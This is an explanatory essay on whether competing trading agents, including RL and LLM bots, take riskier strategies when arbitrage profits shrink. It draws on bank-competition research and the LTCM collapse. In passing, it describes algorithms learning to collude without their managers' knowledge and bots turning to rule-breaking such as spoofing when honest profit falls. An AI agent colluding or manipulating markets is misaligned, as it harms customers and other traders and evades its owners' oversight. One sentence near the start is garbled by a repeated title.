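# Do Competing AI Agents Turn to Riskier Strategies When Easy Profits Run Out?

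## What the question means and what would answer it

Arbitrage is buying and selling the same thing, or equivalent things, at different prices to lock in the difference. Suppose a digital token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another, and a hundred tokens are available at those prices. Closing the gap earns $100 before fees. Ten automated trading programs, or bots, detect the gap at the same moment, and the one that offers the highest fee goes first. One bot offers $10. Another offers $20, since a profit of $80 is better than nothing. The same reasoning applies at $50 and at $90, so the bidding continues until the winner pays $99 and keeps only $1.

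The trade worked, but it now earns the bots' owners $1 each time instead of $100. Competition has used up the safe profit, meaning profit with little chance of loss and no breach of rules. The owners, or the bots themselves if they can learn, may now pursue riskier profits, or they may respond in some more ordinary way.

Bidding wars like this do happen. *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024) includes *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024)

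's record of one, in which two bots sent 85 bids within 14 seconds. The $1 is an extreme case, though. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), an early study of these auctions, some contests left nothing for anyone, but the winning bots still kept most of the revenue on average. Profits also depend on how many bots compete at once, which can differ from how many exist. Blockchains process transactions in batches called blocks, and in the model of *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026), faster blocks make it rarer for several arbitrageurs to land in the same one, so they bid less and keep more. Someone therefore has to measure the easy profits to show that they have gone, because the presence of many bots does not prove it.

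### Four kinds of risk, and who pays

Market risk is the chance of losing money because prices move while a position is held. Whoever put up the capital bears the loss. A bot that buys and sells a token at the same instant isn't exposed to later price changes, but one that holds the token for an hour is. A directional bet takes market risk on purpose, since it makes money only if a price or event goes one way. A hedge is a second position that gains when the original one loses, which reduces market risk but doesn't always remove it.

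Execution risk is the chance of losing money because an attempted trade fails or is only partly completed. In *How riskless is “riskless” arbitrage?*, Kozhan and Tham imagine two traders trying to profit from a price gap between two identical assets, with only one unit of each available at the good price. If one trader buys the cheap unit but the other has already made the matching sale, the buyer must sell at a worse price or keep an unwanted asset. In their simulations, traders could lose money on supposedly riskless trades, and the losses grew with the number of rivals.

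The traders in that story kept the same strategy, but crowding made it riskier. A rise in losses is therefore poor evidence that anyone chose a riskier strategy.

Leverage is the size of an agent's positions relative to its own capital. A fund with $100 of its own money and $900 of borrowed money holds $1,000 of positions. A 1% rise in their value earns the fund 10% on its own money, before interest, while a 10% fall wipes that money out. Lenders bear any losses beyond that. Other people may lose too, because a fund that has to sell quickly pushes down the price of assets they own. *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) points out that individual firms may not take this collective effect into account.

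Rule risk is the chance of punishment or exclusion for manipulating, deceiving or breaking rules. Manipulation is trading or messaging intended to profit by moving a price or misleading others. The *Futures Glossary* from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, calls the result an "artificial price", one that is higher or lower than supply and demand would have made it. Spoofing is a standard example. A trader posts large buy orders, other people see the apparent demand and pay more, and the trader sells to them and cancels the orders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which the CFTC enforces in futures markets, prohibits bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

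Whether a strategy is riskier depends on whose risk is meant. Rule risk measures the danger to the rule-breaker, which can be very different from the harm to others. Where nobody enforces the rules, spoofing may be fairly safe for the spoofer, while the people who bought at the false price lose money. An agent that gives up low-margin arbitrage for manipulation that nobody polices might even lower its own risk.

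A bot has no money of its own, so the account's owner bears its losses. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) covers a bot that mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. The user is responsible for such mistakes.

### The duller responses

The simplest response to thin profits is to leave the market. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) assumes something like this in its model of blockchain arbitrage, where bots enter until expected profit after costs reaches zero. The market can therefore settle at thin profits without any bot becoming reckless. Whether there are formal reasons to expect reckless behavior is a separate question.

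Agents can also specialise. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes learning agents that divide up the field by what each does best, with some exploiting price gaps between markets and others relying on speed or statistical patterns. Specialising can still add risk, because a bot that moves from a plain price gap to a statistical pattern will lose money if the pattern stops holding.

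Agents can also get faster and cut their costs. The bots in *Flash Boys 2.0* steadily reduced the amount of gas, the unit of computation that Ethereum charges for, that each trade used. One trick relied on a token that earned a partial refund. It worked so well that every serious competitor needed it, so it was no longer much of an advantage. Competing this way costs money, but it doesn't necessarily make any single trade riskier.

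Collusion is the response that suits the agents best. Rivals hold back from competing, by agreement or learned habit, so that they all earn more. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "win-win" for the algorithms involved, though it is not one for their customers. An explicit agreement can carry a lot of rule risk, but a learned habit leaves no agreement for a regulator to find. The Bank of England committee warns that collusion could emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

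### Three processes that look alike

Suppose someone watches ten bots for a year, all trading equally often, and sees risky trades rise from 20% of the total to 50%. It is tempting to conclude that the bots became bolder. At the start, eight were cautious and two were reckless. There are at least three ways to get to 50%:

- **The same agents change strategy.** Three cautious bots turn reckless, which makes five out of ten.
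- **Cautious agents leave and bold ones remain.** Six cautious bots quit, which leaves two reckless bots out of four.
- **New agents arrive with new strategies.** Six reckless newcomers join, which makes eight out of sixteen.

Only the first involves any agent changing its behaviour, and the overall percentage cannot tell them apart.

*Second Thoughts* (2026), a simulation of bots trading between a blockchain exchange and a conventional one, shows how a cautious strategy can lose share to a riskier one. One bot weighs the expected gain against the risk and skips the poor prospects. Its rival pursues every trade, including those the careful bot declines, so the riskier trades still happen even though neither bot changes its rules. If enough of those trades go badly, the market will select for caution instead.

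Researchers can separate the processes if they can follow individual traders. Wu and Öz followed bots on Base, a fast, low-fee blockchain, around a July 2025 change that ordered transactions in much shorter time slices. They studied bots that search for opportunities while their transactions are running. After the change, 741 of these bots disappeared, 120 arrived and 37 stayed. Among those that stayed, the median number of market checks before a trade fell from 39 to 12. Exit, entry and changes in behavior therefore happened together, with exit involving by far the most bots. However, the trigger was a rule change, so the results are not evidence of how thinner profits affect traders.

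Their count treats each blockchain address as a separate bot, but Wu and Öz think a real redesign is more likely to appear under a new address. An operator who changes strategy could therefore be counted as one bot leaving and another arriving.

The distinction matters in practice because testing an agent before release might reveal that it turns reckless under pressure, but it won't stop a market from driving out the careful agents.

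### What kind of agent is it?

A fixed trading program keeps the same strategy until somebody rewrites its rules. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent is trained by trial and error, and actions that earned more reward become more likely. While it is still learning, it can drift into a new strategy without anyone choosing it, though this usually takes many rounds. An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, that acts over many steps with tools such as email, payments or trading. It reasons from its instructions and whatever it reads along the way, so a message about falling profits could change its next move.

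Anand and colleagues had RL agents and language models play investors deciding whether to pull money out of a fund in the same simulation. The RL agents all pulled out, even when the fund was healthy. In training, leaving had always paid a little, while staying had sometimes paid nothing, and each time it paid nothing, the agents lowered their estimate of its value. The language models never abandoned a healthy fund. In middling conditions, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some withdrew while others stayed.

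The RL result is a reason not to assume that pressure always makes agents take more risks. Learning from losses made these agents favor the safe option too much, and they all ended up worse off.

Real markets offer much less evidence about language models than about people and conventional programs. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body, found that generative AI was not understood to be in use for direct trading in wholesale markets. Where firms do use AI, limits on prices, order sizes and positions are applied outside the model. In *Agents of change* (2026), a Bank of England speech, Breeden said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In retail markets, however, Coinbase began letting assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts in June 2026, within limits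 the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

### Four questions for every case

To tell whether shrinking safe profits caused a change, or merely came before it, one has to ask:

1. What shrank? It could be the profit on each trade, the number of opportunities, or just one trader's share of them.
2. What did the agents do next? They may have taken on one of the four kinds of risk, or chosen a duller response.
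3. Did the same agents change, or did the population change around them?
4. What else could explain it? The usual suspects are better technology, new markets and weak enforcement.

The last question is often the hardest. A faster computer can make a new strategy possible in the same year that the old one stops being profitable. The order of events then won't settle which change mattered, but a comparison group helps a lot.

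*How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (Breckenfelder, 2020) compares large Stockholm stocks before and after a reform in October 2009. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs can react to news in under a millisecond, and they account for about half of US share trading. The reform reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a share price can move, for most of the stocks in the study. Some stocks kept their old tick size, and others got smaller ticks but no new high-frequency firms. New firms entered the stocks whose ticks fell to unprecedented lows relative to their prices, and speculative trades in those stocks rose from about 29% to 41% of high-frequency trading.

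This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. All the stocks traded on the same exchange in the same months, so a general improvement in technology or a lapse in enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference. The stocks with smaller ticks but no new rivals also strengthen the evidence, because their liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, held steady or improved, while liquidity worsened in the stocks where rivals arrived.

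It still does not fully answer the question. Breckenfelder compares levels of competition, and the fall in market-makers' profits is part of the reasoning behind the comparison rather than a measured result. "Speculative" here means using speed to take a competitor's out-of-date quote after news arrives. That can raise costs for ordinary investors, but it is not obviously riskier for the firm doing it. The 41% is a share of all high-frequency trading, so it would rise whether existing firms switched to speculative strategies or new firms arrived with them.

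## Why thin profits might or might not encourage risk

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless, and biologists have asked whether hunger makes animals take more risks. Their answers involve several mechanisms. One requires only an agent that tries to make as much money as it can. Others require a prize, a threat of closure or somebody else to absorb the losses. A few of the mechanisms lead to more caution.

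### Taking the next-best option

The simplest argument is that thin profits can lead a bot to take more risk even if its attitude to risk stays the same. Suppose a bot can make one trade an hour. It can take a safe arbitrage worth $10, or a directional bet that wins $50 half the time and loses $40 the other half, which is worth $5 on average. A bot that maximises expected profit takes the arbitrage. If competition cuts the arbitrage to $1, the same rule leads the bot to take the bet, and its owner has an even chance of losing $40 each hour.

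Thin safe profits can push an agent towards risk only if scarcity, usually of capital, forces it to choose between the safe trade and the bet. A bot with enough capital and computing time for both trades was already making both. The squeeze cuts its average earnings from $15 an hour to $6 but leaves its exposure to losses unchanged. The bet's share of those earnings rises from a third to five-sixths, so anyone looking at where the money came from would think the bot had turned towards risk, even though it is making the same trades as before.

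The bet also has to stay profitable. Every other bot that lost the arbitrage will be looking for a replacement, and if they all find the same one, its average profit may fall below zero too, making it better to do nothing than to make either trade. An owner who dislikes risk will stop even earlier. If the owner would give up $6 an hour to avoid the bet's swings, the bet is worth −$1 an hour to them. A bot could also borrow to make the safe trade bigger, as some hedge funds did before 1998 and 2007.

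### Having something to lose

A different argument concerns rule-breaking. An agent's franchise value is the present value of the future profits it would lose if it failed or was excluded from the market. A large franchise value gives the agent a reason to follow the rules.

Let π be the safe profit in each period and δ the discount factor, meaning what a dollar next period is worth today. The future profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). Now suppose breaking a rule brings a one-off gain g and a probability p of exclusion. An agent that cares only about money obeys the rule as long as

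g ≤ pδπ/(1−δ)

With δ = 0.99 and p = 0.02, the results are:

| Safe profit per period (π) | Gain from breaking the rule (g) | Largest gain the agent will refuse | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 198 | Obeys |
| 10 | 50 | 19.8 | Breaks the rule |
| 10 | 5 | 19.8 | Obeys |

When profit falls from 100 to 10, an obedient agent starts breaking the rules, even though neither the agent nor the rules have changed. The last row shows the main objection, which is that if the gain from cheating shrinks in the same proportion as honest profit, the agent still obeys. Dividing both sides by π shows that, with these numbers, the agent refuses any gain worth less than 1.98 periods of honest profit, whatever the size of that profit.

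So the argument holds only if cheating stays profitable while honest trading becomes less so. That is plausible for spoofing, since other traders may react just as strongly to fake orders after price gaps have closed. It is less plausible for a bot that cheats to reach the front of the queue for the same arbitrage, because the profit from that arbitrage has shrunk too.

The other two terms matter just as much. With δ at 0.9 instead of 0.99, the limit at a profit of 100 drops from 198 to 18, so an impatient agent breaks the rule while profits are still high. A program scored only on today's profit behaves as if δ were zero, so franchise value does not restrain it. Exclusion must also cause the operator a real loss. Wu and Öz suspected that redesigned bots reappear under new blockchain addresses, and an operator who can do that after a ban loses very little.

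The same comparison between a gain today and lost profits later can hold a cartel together, including one that algorithms learn for themselves.

### Letting someone else take the loss

A bet that wins $20 with probability 0.4 and loses $20 otherwise loses $4 on average, so a sensible owner refuses it. But if the owner has only $10 in the account and isn't liable for losses beyond that, the owner's average result becomes 0.4 × $20 minus 0.6 × $10, a gain of $2. The bet is no better overall, because a lender, an exchange or an insurer now bears an expected loss of $6.

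Limited loss alone doesn't explain a change in behaviour, because the owner could have walked away just as easily when arbitrage was lucrative. Thin profits matter because they can leave the owner with less accumulated profit to lose. This bet appeals to anyone who stands to lose less than about $13. A bot's owner with $10 of starting capital and $10 of accumulated profit has $20 at stake and turns it down. If fees and bad trades then wipe out the accumulated profit, the same owner has only $10 at stake and accepts.

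Future profits can also discourage risk, because a firm that fails loses them. In *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, Park and Peristiani explain that deposit insurance gives bank shareholders a reason to gamble, but that at a safe bank with a valuable franchise, the fear of losing the franchise is stronger. They used data from 1986 to 1992 to estimate how risky a bank has to be before the incentive to gamble outweighs that fear.

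Creditors can anticipate this. If the exchange demands $20 of collateral before it accepts the bet, the owner again bears the whole loss and the bet is no longer attractive. The incentive to take the risk is therefore strongest where creditors can't see it, or where someone has promised to cover the creditors' losses.

### The long argument about banks

Both mechanisms apply to banks, which have licences worth keeping and depositors or insurers who can end up with the losses. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) combines both in one model. Banks attract deposits by offering higher interest, then choose between prudent loans and a gamble. A regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. Banks choose the prudent loans when the inequality above holds, with p replaced by the chance that the gamble fails.

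In an invented example, each $100 of deposits earns $10 a year in prudent loans. The gamble earns $14 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so it averages only $8.40. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the bank pays depositors $9, prudent lending leaves it $1 a year. The gamble leaves it $5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because a failed bank closes without paying what it owes, so the average is $3. Gambling therefore brings in an extra $2 this year, but it also carries a 40% chance of losing future profits worth $9. That expected loss of $3.60 is larger than the $2 gain, so the bank stays prudent.

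Now competition pushes the deposit rate up to $9.50. Prudent lending leaves 50 cents and the gamble leaves $2.70, so the temptation to gamble is $2.20. Future profits have halved to $4.50, so a 40% chance of losing them costs $1.80. The bank gambles because the temptation is larger than that cost.

The temptation grew from $2 to $2.20 because the bank always pays the higher interest if it lends prudently, but only 60% of the time if it gambles. This is a good answer to the objection that g should shrink along with π, but it relies on competition raising the cost of borrowed money. It doesn't apply to bots that compete for a price gap with their owners' own capital.

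Hellmann and colleagues found that requiring banks to put more of their own money at risk, the obvious remedy for gambling, can make gambling more attractive. Capital is expensive, so holding more of it lowers a bank's future profits and therefore its franchise value. For a sufficiently farsighted bank, that loss outweighs the benefit of having more at stake. Hellmann and colleagues favoured combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects profits directly.

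Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, had earlier used franchise value to explain why American banks only ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s, although deposit insurance had given them an incentive to gamble for about fifty years. Keeley argued that competition had eroded what the banks had to lose, so they bought riskier assets and held less capital. The 1988 working paper version tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Hellmann and colleagues report that Keeley found a direct relationship between the reforms that increased competition, the fall in franchise values and the rise in bank failures. But the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so the timing alone can't show that competition caused the failures.

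Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, thought the theory that competition makes banks take more risk was fragile and the evidence "mixed". They objected that the usual models include competition for deposits but not for borrowers. When banks compete for borrowers, loan rates fall, and lower rates lead borrowers to take fewer risks.

This argument also relies on limited loss, but here it is the borrower whose loss is limited. Suppose a business can choose a safe project that earns $12, or a risky one that earns $18 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, in which case it doesn't pay its interest. If the interest is $2, the safe project leaves the business $10 and the risky one $9.60 on average, so it does better with the safe project. If a bank with no rivals charges $6, the safe project leaves $6 and the risky one $7.20 on average, so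 the bank's higher margin pushes the business toward the risky project.

Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2005), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, examined about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and a larger set of banks in 134 countries between 1993 and 2004. Banks in more concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the business, were more profitable and also more likely to fail. This conflicts with the franchise-value argument, which predicts that profitable banks will be careful. But concentration isn't assigned at random, and whatever made a market concentrated might also have made its banks more likely to fail.

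Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010 and showed that the relationship between competition and bank failures can be U-shaped. When there is little competition, an increase reduces failures because borrowers pay less interest and take fewer risks. Beyond a certain point, more competition increases failures because the interest on good loans no longer covers the losses on bad ones.

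#### Evidence from a population cutoff

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses an unusually clean test of competition from nineteenth-century America. Anyone founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much capital as in a smaller town. When a new census put a town over that line, the higher requirement applied to new banks but not existing ones. Existing banks in two similar towns, one just above 6,000 and one just below, therefore differed mainly in how easily a rival could enter. There was also no deposit insurance or central bank to complicate the comparison.

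A 2019 draft by Carlson and colleagues reports that, over the following decade, existing banks in the protected towns expanded their lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less. They also held more capital relative to their assets, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower, a large difference given that only about 4% of banks failed overall. In *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) found that the results mostly held up under different checks, though the choice of towns and control variables could affect them.

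This is better evidence that competition caused risk than anything from the 1980s, but it is weaker evidence about why. The lending gap appeared immediately after the census, before rivals had time to arrive, even in towns where the number of banks never changed. Banks may have cared less about a franchise they expected to lose. They may also have lent heavily to win customers and keep rivals out, and Carlson and colleagues think deterrence was at least part of it. Insofar as deterrence was the motive, banks were taking risks to defend their profits rather than because the profits had gone.

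Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, come closer to observing the whole chain from competition to lower profits to greater risk. They identified outside changes in the competitive pressure on individual banks and found that more pressure reduced profits, pricing power and franchise values. It also increased risk and led banks to offer more of the riskier services outside traditional banking.

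A bank can become more likely to fail even as its managers take less risk. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thinner margins bring banks closer to failure, and they may respond by making safer loans. They still fail more often, because a bank earning $1 on each $100 of loans can absorb much smaller losses than one earning $5. Someone who only counted failures could wrongly conclude that the managers had taken more risk.

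Different measures can therefore give different answers about the same banks. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that results varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability. The causal studies make it hard to casually dismiss the franchise-value argument for banks, but they don't justify applying it to every market with thin margins.

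### Contests with a single prize

Suppose ten agents are competing for one prize, which goes to whoever has the most money at the end. They are tied at zero, so each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-breaking draw. If one of them then bets $1 on a fair coin, its chance of winning the prize rises to 50%, because winning the bet would put it ahead of the others. Even an unfair bet that wins only 30% of the time would triple its chance.

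The other nine now have less than a 6% chance each, so they have a strong reason to start flipping coins too. Once all ten do, each has a 10% chance again, but with much more risk and no benefit to anyone.

The crucial assumption is that finishing last is no worse than finishing second. If nine of the ten agents receive a prize and only the worst gets nothing, a tied agent has a 90% chance of a prize, and flipping the coin cuts that to 50%. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives the general rule that riskier performance is better when fewer than half of the contestants win, and safer performance is better when more than half do. A leaderboard that celebrates the top agent therefore encourages risk, while a risk manager who removes the bottom one discourages it.

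The incentive can be strong enough to make people persist with bets that lose money on average. *Gambling in contests* (Seel and Strack, 2013) models players whose wealth rises and falls at random. Each player decides privately when to stop, anyone whose wealth reaches zero is out, and the richest player wins. Expected losses are greatest when the odds are moderately bad rather than terrible. Embrey, Seel and Reiss ran the game as a laboratory experiment, and they compare its players to a manager who delays cancelling a losing project because only the top performer gets paid.

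Being behind adds to the pressure to take risks. Rtischev gives the example of a sailing boat that leaves the leader's course for one it expects to be slower, because it is unlikely to overtake by following. Rtischev also describes work by Aron and Lazear in which a struggling firm abandons a product to develop a risky substitute, which pushes the market leader to switch as well.

Fund managers looked like a real example for a while. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more over the rest of the year than winning funds did, as one would expect if managers were gambling to catch up before the annual ranking.

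In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the exercise with daily returns, and the effect vanished. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, too few to measure volatility well. The monthly figures were also biased, and this bias produced the apparent gambling. It arises when one day's return helps predict the next, because small moves in the same direction add up to a large one by the end of the month.

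A contest with one large prize encourages gambling whether profits are thin or ample. Thin profits matter if they leave the agents nearly tied or make the prize the only income worth having.

### Needing to clear a threshold

A small bird has to eat a certain amount before nightfall or it dies. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how this should affect its choice of food. The bird should stick to a steady source if that will provide enough, and otherwise try a variable one, which gives it at least a small chance of surviving.

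The same arithmetic applies to a bot that costs $5 a day to run, if its owner shuts it down on any day it earns less than that. Besides earning its safe profit, the bot can make a side bet that wins or loses $3 on a coin flip.

- **Safe profit of $10:** the bot ends the day with $7 or $13 if it bets, so it survives either way.
- **Safe profit of $6:** the bot survives for certain without the bet, but betting leaves it with $3 or $9. It should stop betting.
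- **Safe profit of $3:** the bot closes for certain without the bet, while betting leaves it with nothing or $6. It should bet.

The bot therefore becomes more cautious as profits fall from $10 to $6, then bolder as they fall from $6 to $3. A researcher who saw only the first drop would reach the opposite conclusion from one who saw only the second.

Kacelnik and El Mouden's 2013 review found mixed evidence that real animals follow the rule. Hunger doesn't reliably make animals take more risks, even though they have had a very long time to adapt. A trading bot can respond to the threshold only if it can recognise it, either from its instructions or from experience of closures in training. The bot's owner can also pay the $5.

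#### The threshold can choose the agents

The mix of bots can change even if no bot understands any of this or changes its strategy. Suppose 100 cautious bots never make the side bet and 100 bold bots always do. At a safe profit of $6, all the cautious bots survive the first day and half of the bold ones close, so a third of the remaining bots are bold. At $3, every cautious bot closes and about 50 bold ones remain, so the market is entirely bold.

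Half of the remaining bold bots close the next day, and after a week there will probably be none left. Selection produces a lasting population of bold bots only if new ones keep replacing the losers, for instance because people copy the lucky survivors. Those people would be copying a strategy that fails half the time, but they wouldn't see the bots that failed.

### When cheating is what makes profits thin

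In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer argues that competition can spread conduct that people condemn, even when those doing it are no greedier than anyone else. He applies this argument to child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and commercial activities by universities.

Suppose a factory employing adults makes a shirt for $10 and sells it for $11. A rival hires children, makes the shirt for $8 and sells it for $9. If the first factory matches that price, it loses $1 on every shirt. It can hire children too, cut costs some other way, or close.

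Here the cheating came first and the thin profits followed. Low profits led the remaining honest firms to cheat, but they did not cause the first firm's misconduct. Someone who saw only the collapse in honest margins and the cheating that followed could mistakenly blame low profits for all of it. The same could happen among trading bots if one of them found an illicit way to outbid the rest.

Shleifer still saw a long-run benefit in competition, because it makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour. The factory example also depends on weak enforcement. If the rival had to pay a $3 fine for every shirt, child labour would cost $11 and adult labour would be cheaper.

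### Why some easy profit should remain

All of these arguments assume that competition can use up the safe profits. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz showed why it shouldn't use them up completely. Finding mispriced assets costs money. If prices were always right, nobody would earn anything from looking, so people would stop looking and prices would go wrong again.

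If price gaps are worth $20 an hour in total and are shared equally among bots that each cost $1 an hour to run, twenty bots can break even. With forty bots, each earns 50 cents an hour, which is 50 cents less than it costs to run, so some leave. Profit before costs therefore settles at about $1 an hour per bot instead of falling to zero.

But franchise value depends on profit after costs, which falls to zero for the bot that only just breaks even. That bot would lose nothing if it were excluded, so any gain from breaking a rule gives it a reason to do so. A more efficient bot with running costs of 40 cents an hour would lose a profit of 60 cents an hour. If the theory is right, rule-breaking should begin among the least efficient competitors rather than evenly across the market.

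Entry costs change this. Hellmann and colleagues point out that a bank will only enter a market if its future profits cover the cost of entry. By the same logic, if δ is 0.99, nobody will spend $1,000 building a bot unless they expect it to earn about $10 per period. New bots stop entering once expected profits fall below that level, so the established bots keep a franchise worth around $1,000. If entry costs too little to leave banks with enough to lose, Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the government charge for the licence.

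## Hedge funds in 1998 and 2007: more borrowing as spreads shrank

Borrowing is one way to keep profits up when a safe trade starts to pay less. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, its investors expect a 10% return, and its trade earns 1%. Ignoring interest, the fund needs $1,000 of positions, or leverage of 10, to earn $10. If competition cuts the trade's return to 0.25%, the fund needs $4,000 of positions, or leverage of 40, to earn the same $10. A 2.5% fall in the value of its positions would then lose the fund all $100 of its own money, instead of $25.

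The fund could also leave its leverage at 10 and earn 2.5%, so the extra borrowing depends on somebody insisting on a 10% return. Investors or managers often do so at hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and wealthy people. The investors can leave, and the managers typically keep 15 to 25% of new profits, as Edwards (1999) explains in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*.

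### Waiting for two prices to meet

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in February 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had run bond arbitrage at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. LTCM's basic strategy was the convergence trade, in which it bought the cheaper of two similar assets, sold the more expensive one short, and waited for the prices to meet. Selling short means selling a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back for less.

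US government bonds gave a simple example. Investors pay slightly more for the newest bond because it is easier to sell. Once the government issues another, the previous one loses that premium. LTCM could profit from this by selling the newest bond short and buying an almost identical older one. If interest rates changed, both prices moved by about the same amount, so the gain on one bond offset the loss on the other.

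LTCM borrowed to turn small profit margins into large returns on its own capital. *Arbitrage*, MacKenzie's history based on interviews with traders, describes a $5 billion position involving swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. The trade made $35 million, or 0.7% of the position. But LTCM had put up only $100–125 million of its own capital, so it earned 28–35% on that capital in eight months or less.

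A convergence trade of this kind makes a profit if the fund can hold it until the bonds mature. The danger is that the price gap widens first and the lenders demand repayment before it narrows. For a few years this hardly mattered, and LTCM's investors earned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

### The imitators arrive

Other firms noticed LTCM's profits, and Meriwether recalled that bosses were asking their traders why they couldn't make $2 billion too. A new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in one month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades by placing the two halves of a trade with different banks, but a rival who saw one half could often guess the other.

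At first the copying probably helped LTCM, because other people's purchases closed the price gaps sooner. But LTCM then had trouble finding its next trade. Eric Rosenfeld, an LTCM partner, answered "Yes, big" when MacKenzie asked him whether opportunities had dried up over the years.

Meriwether's group had already faced thinner profits in the 1980s, when the obvious arbitrage opportunities in the United States diminished. It responded by building better mathematical models and looking for price gaps abroad. LTCM looked abroad too, especially in Europe, where it had fewer competitors. So its managers looked for new opportunities before they turned to reckless strategies.

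### Giving money back without getting smaller

In September 1997, Meriwether told investors that LTCM had too much capital and would return almost half of it. *Hedge fund shrinks capital* (CNNfn, 1997) described this as an attempt to boost returns as opportunities in international bond markets shrank. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) found that the fund returned about $2.7 billion at the end of 1997 but apparently kept its positions the same size.

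That left LTCM with $4.8 billion of capital instead of $7.5 billion. Its assets were roughly $125 billion, so its leverage rose from about 17 to about 26 times capital. LTCM was borrowing only slightly more, but it had much less money to absorb a loss. A $5 billion loss would now have wiped out the fund instead of just hurting it badly.

This is about as close as either episode comes to showing the same agents raising their leverage because safe profits had shrunk. But MacKenzie also reports that LTCM's leverage had already ranged between 14 and 31 from 1994 to 1997, and that the five biggest investment banks averaged 27 at the end of 1998. LTCM was also highly leveraged when its trades were very profitable. Thin profits explain why it returned capital instead of leaving it idle, but not why a fund of this kind was so leveraged in the first place.

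The partners also do not appear to have been gambling with other people's money. CNNfn reported that they would take no part of the payout, so they kept their own money in the fund and took on a larger share of any loss. They also had some reason to think they were being careful, since the fund's returns had been steadier than its risk model predicted. Still, the Working Group points out that managers who want the highest return and fees on each dollar of capital have an incentive to borrow more.

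### Options and mergers

LTCM also moved further from bonds. In 1997 it sold large quantities of five-year options on stock indices, which are contracts that can pay the buyer a lot if share prices swing widely. Banks wanted these options to protect savings products that guaranteed customers against losses. The prices they paid implied that the main US index would have a volatility of 20% a year or more, although it had been 10–13% for several years. LTCM expected volatility to stay below the implied level, and it hedged against the market rising or falling overall.

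The fund also took positions in companies that planned to merge. These positions make money if the merger goes ahead and can lose a lot if it doesn't, so they are much closer to directional bets than to trades in pairs of nearly identical bonds.

According to *Long-Term Capital Management* (2016), a blog history, LTCM made these moves because it had run out of good bond trades. MacKenzie presents the options trade as a response to an unusual price gap that opened in 1997. Both explanations could be true, and LTCM might have sold the options even if bond arbitrage had still been lucrative. LTCM also lost money on older kinds of trades. Index options and swaps, which had long been part of its ordinary business, together produced about two-thirds of its losses.

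### How one sale forces another

The imitators had also created crowding, a problem in which many traders hold such similar positions that one trader's forced sale hurts the others. Suppose two funds each have $100 of their own money and $1,000 of the same asset, and their lenders cap leverage at 10.

1. Somebody else sells, and the price falls by 2%. Each fund now has $980 of positions and $80 of its own money.
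2. With $80, a fund may hold only $800 of positions, so each fund has to sell $180.
3. Those sales push the price down again, which costs both funds more of their own money.
4. Both have to sell again, even if they are certain that the asset is worth more.

If the limit were 4 and each fund held $400, the same 2% fall would force each to sell only $24. Extra leverage therefore increases both the first loss and the sales that follow it.

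In July 1998, Salomon Brothers closed its US arbitrage desk, which had lost about $200 million that year. The people it assigned to sell the desk's positions weren't accountable for the losses, so they sold quickly. This hurt every firm with similar trades. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt. LTCM had little money in Russia, but other arbitrageurs who lost money there sold whatever else they owned. Frightened investors also rushed into the safest assets, which were often the ones LTCM had sold short.

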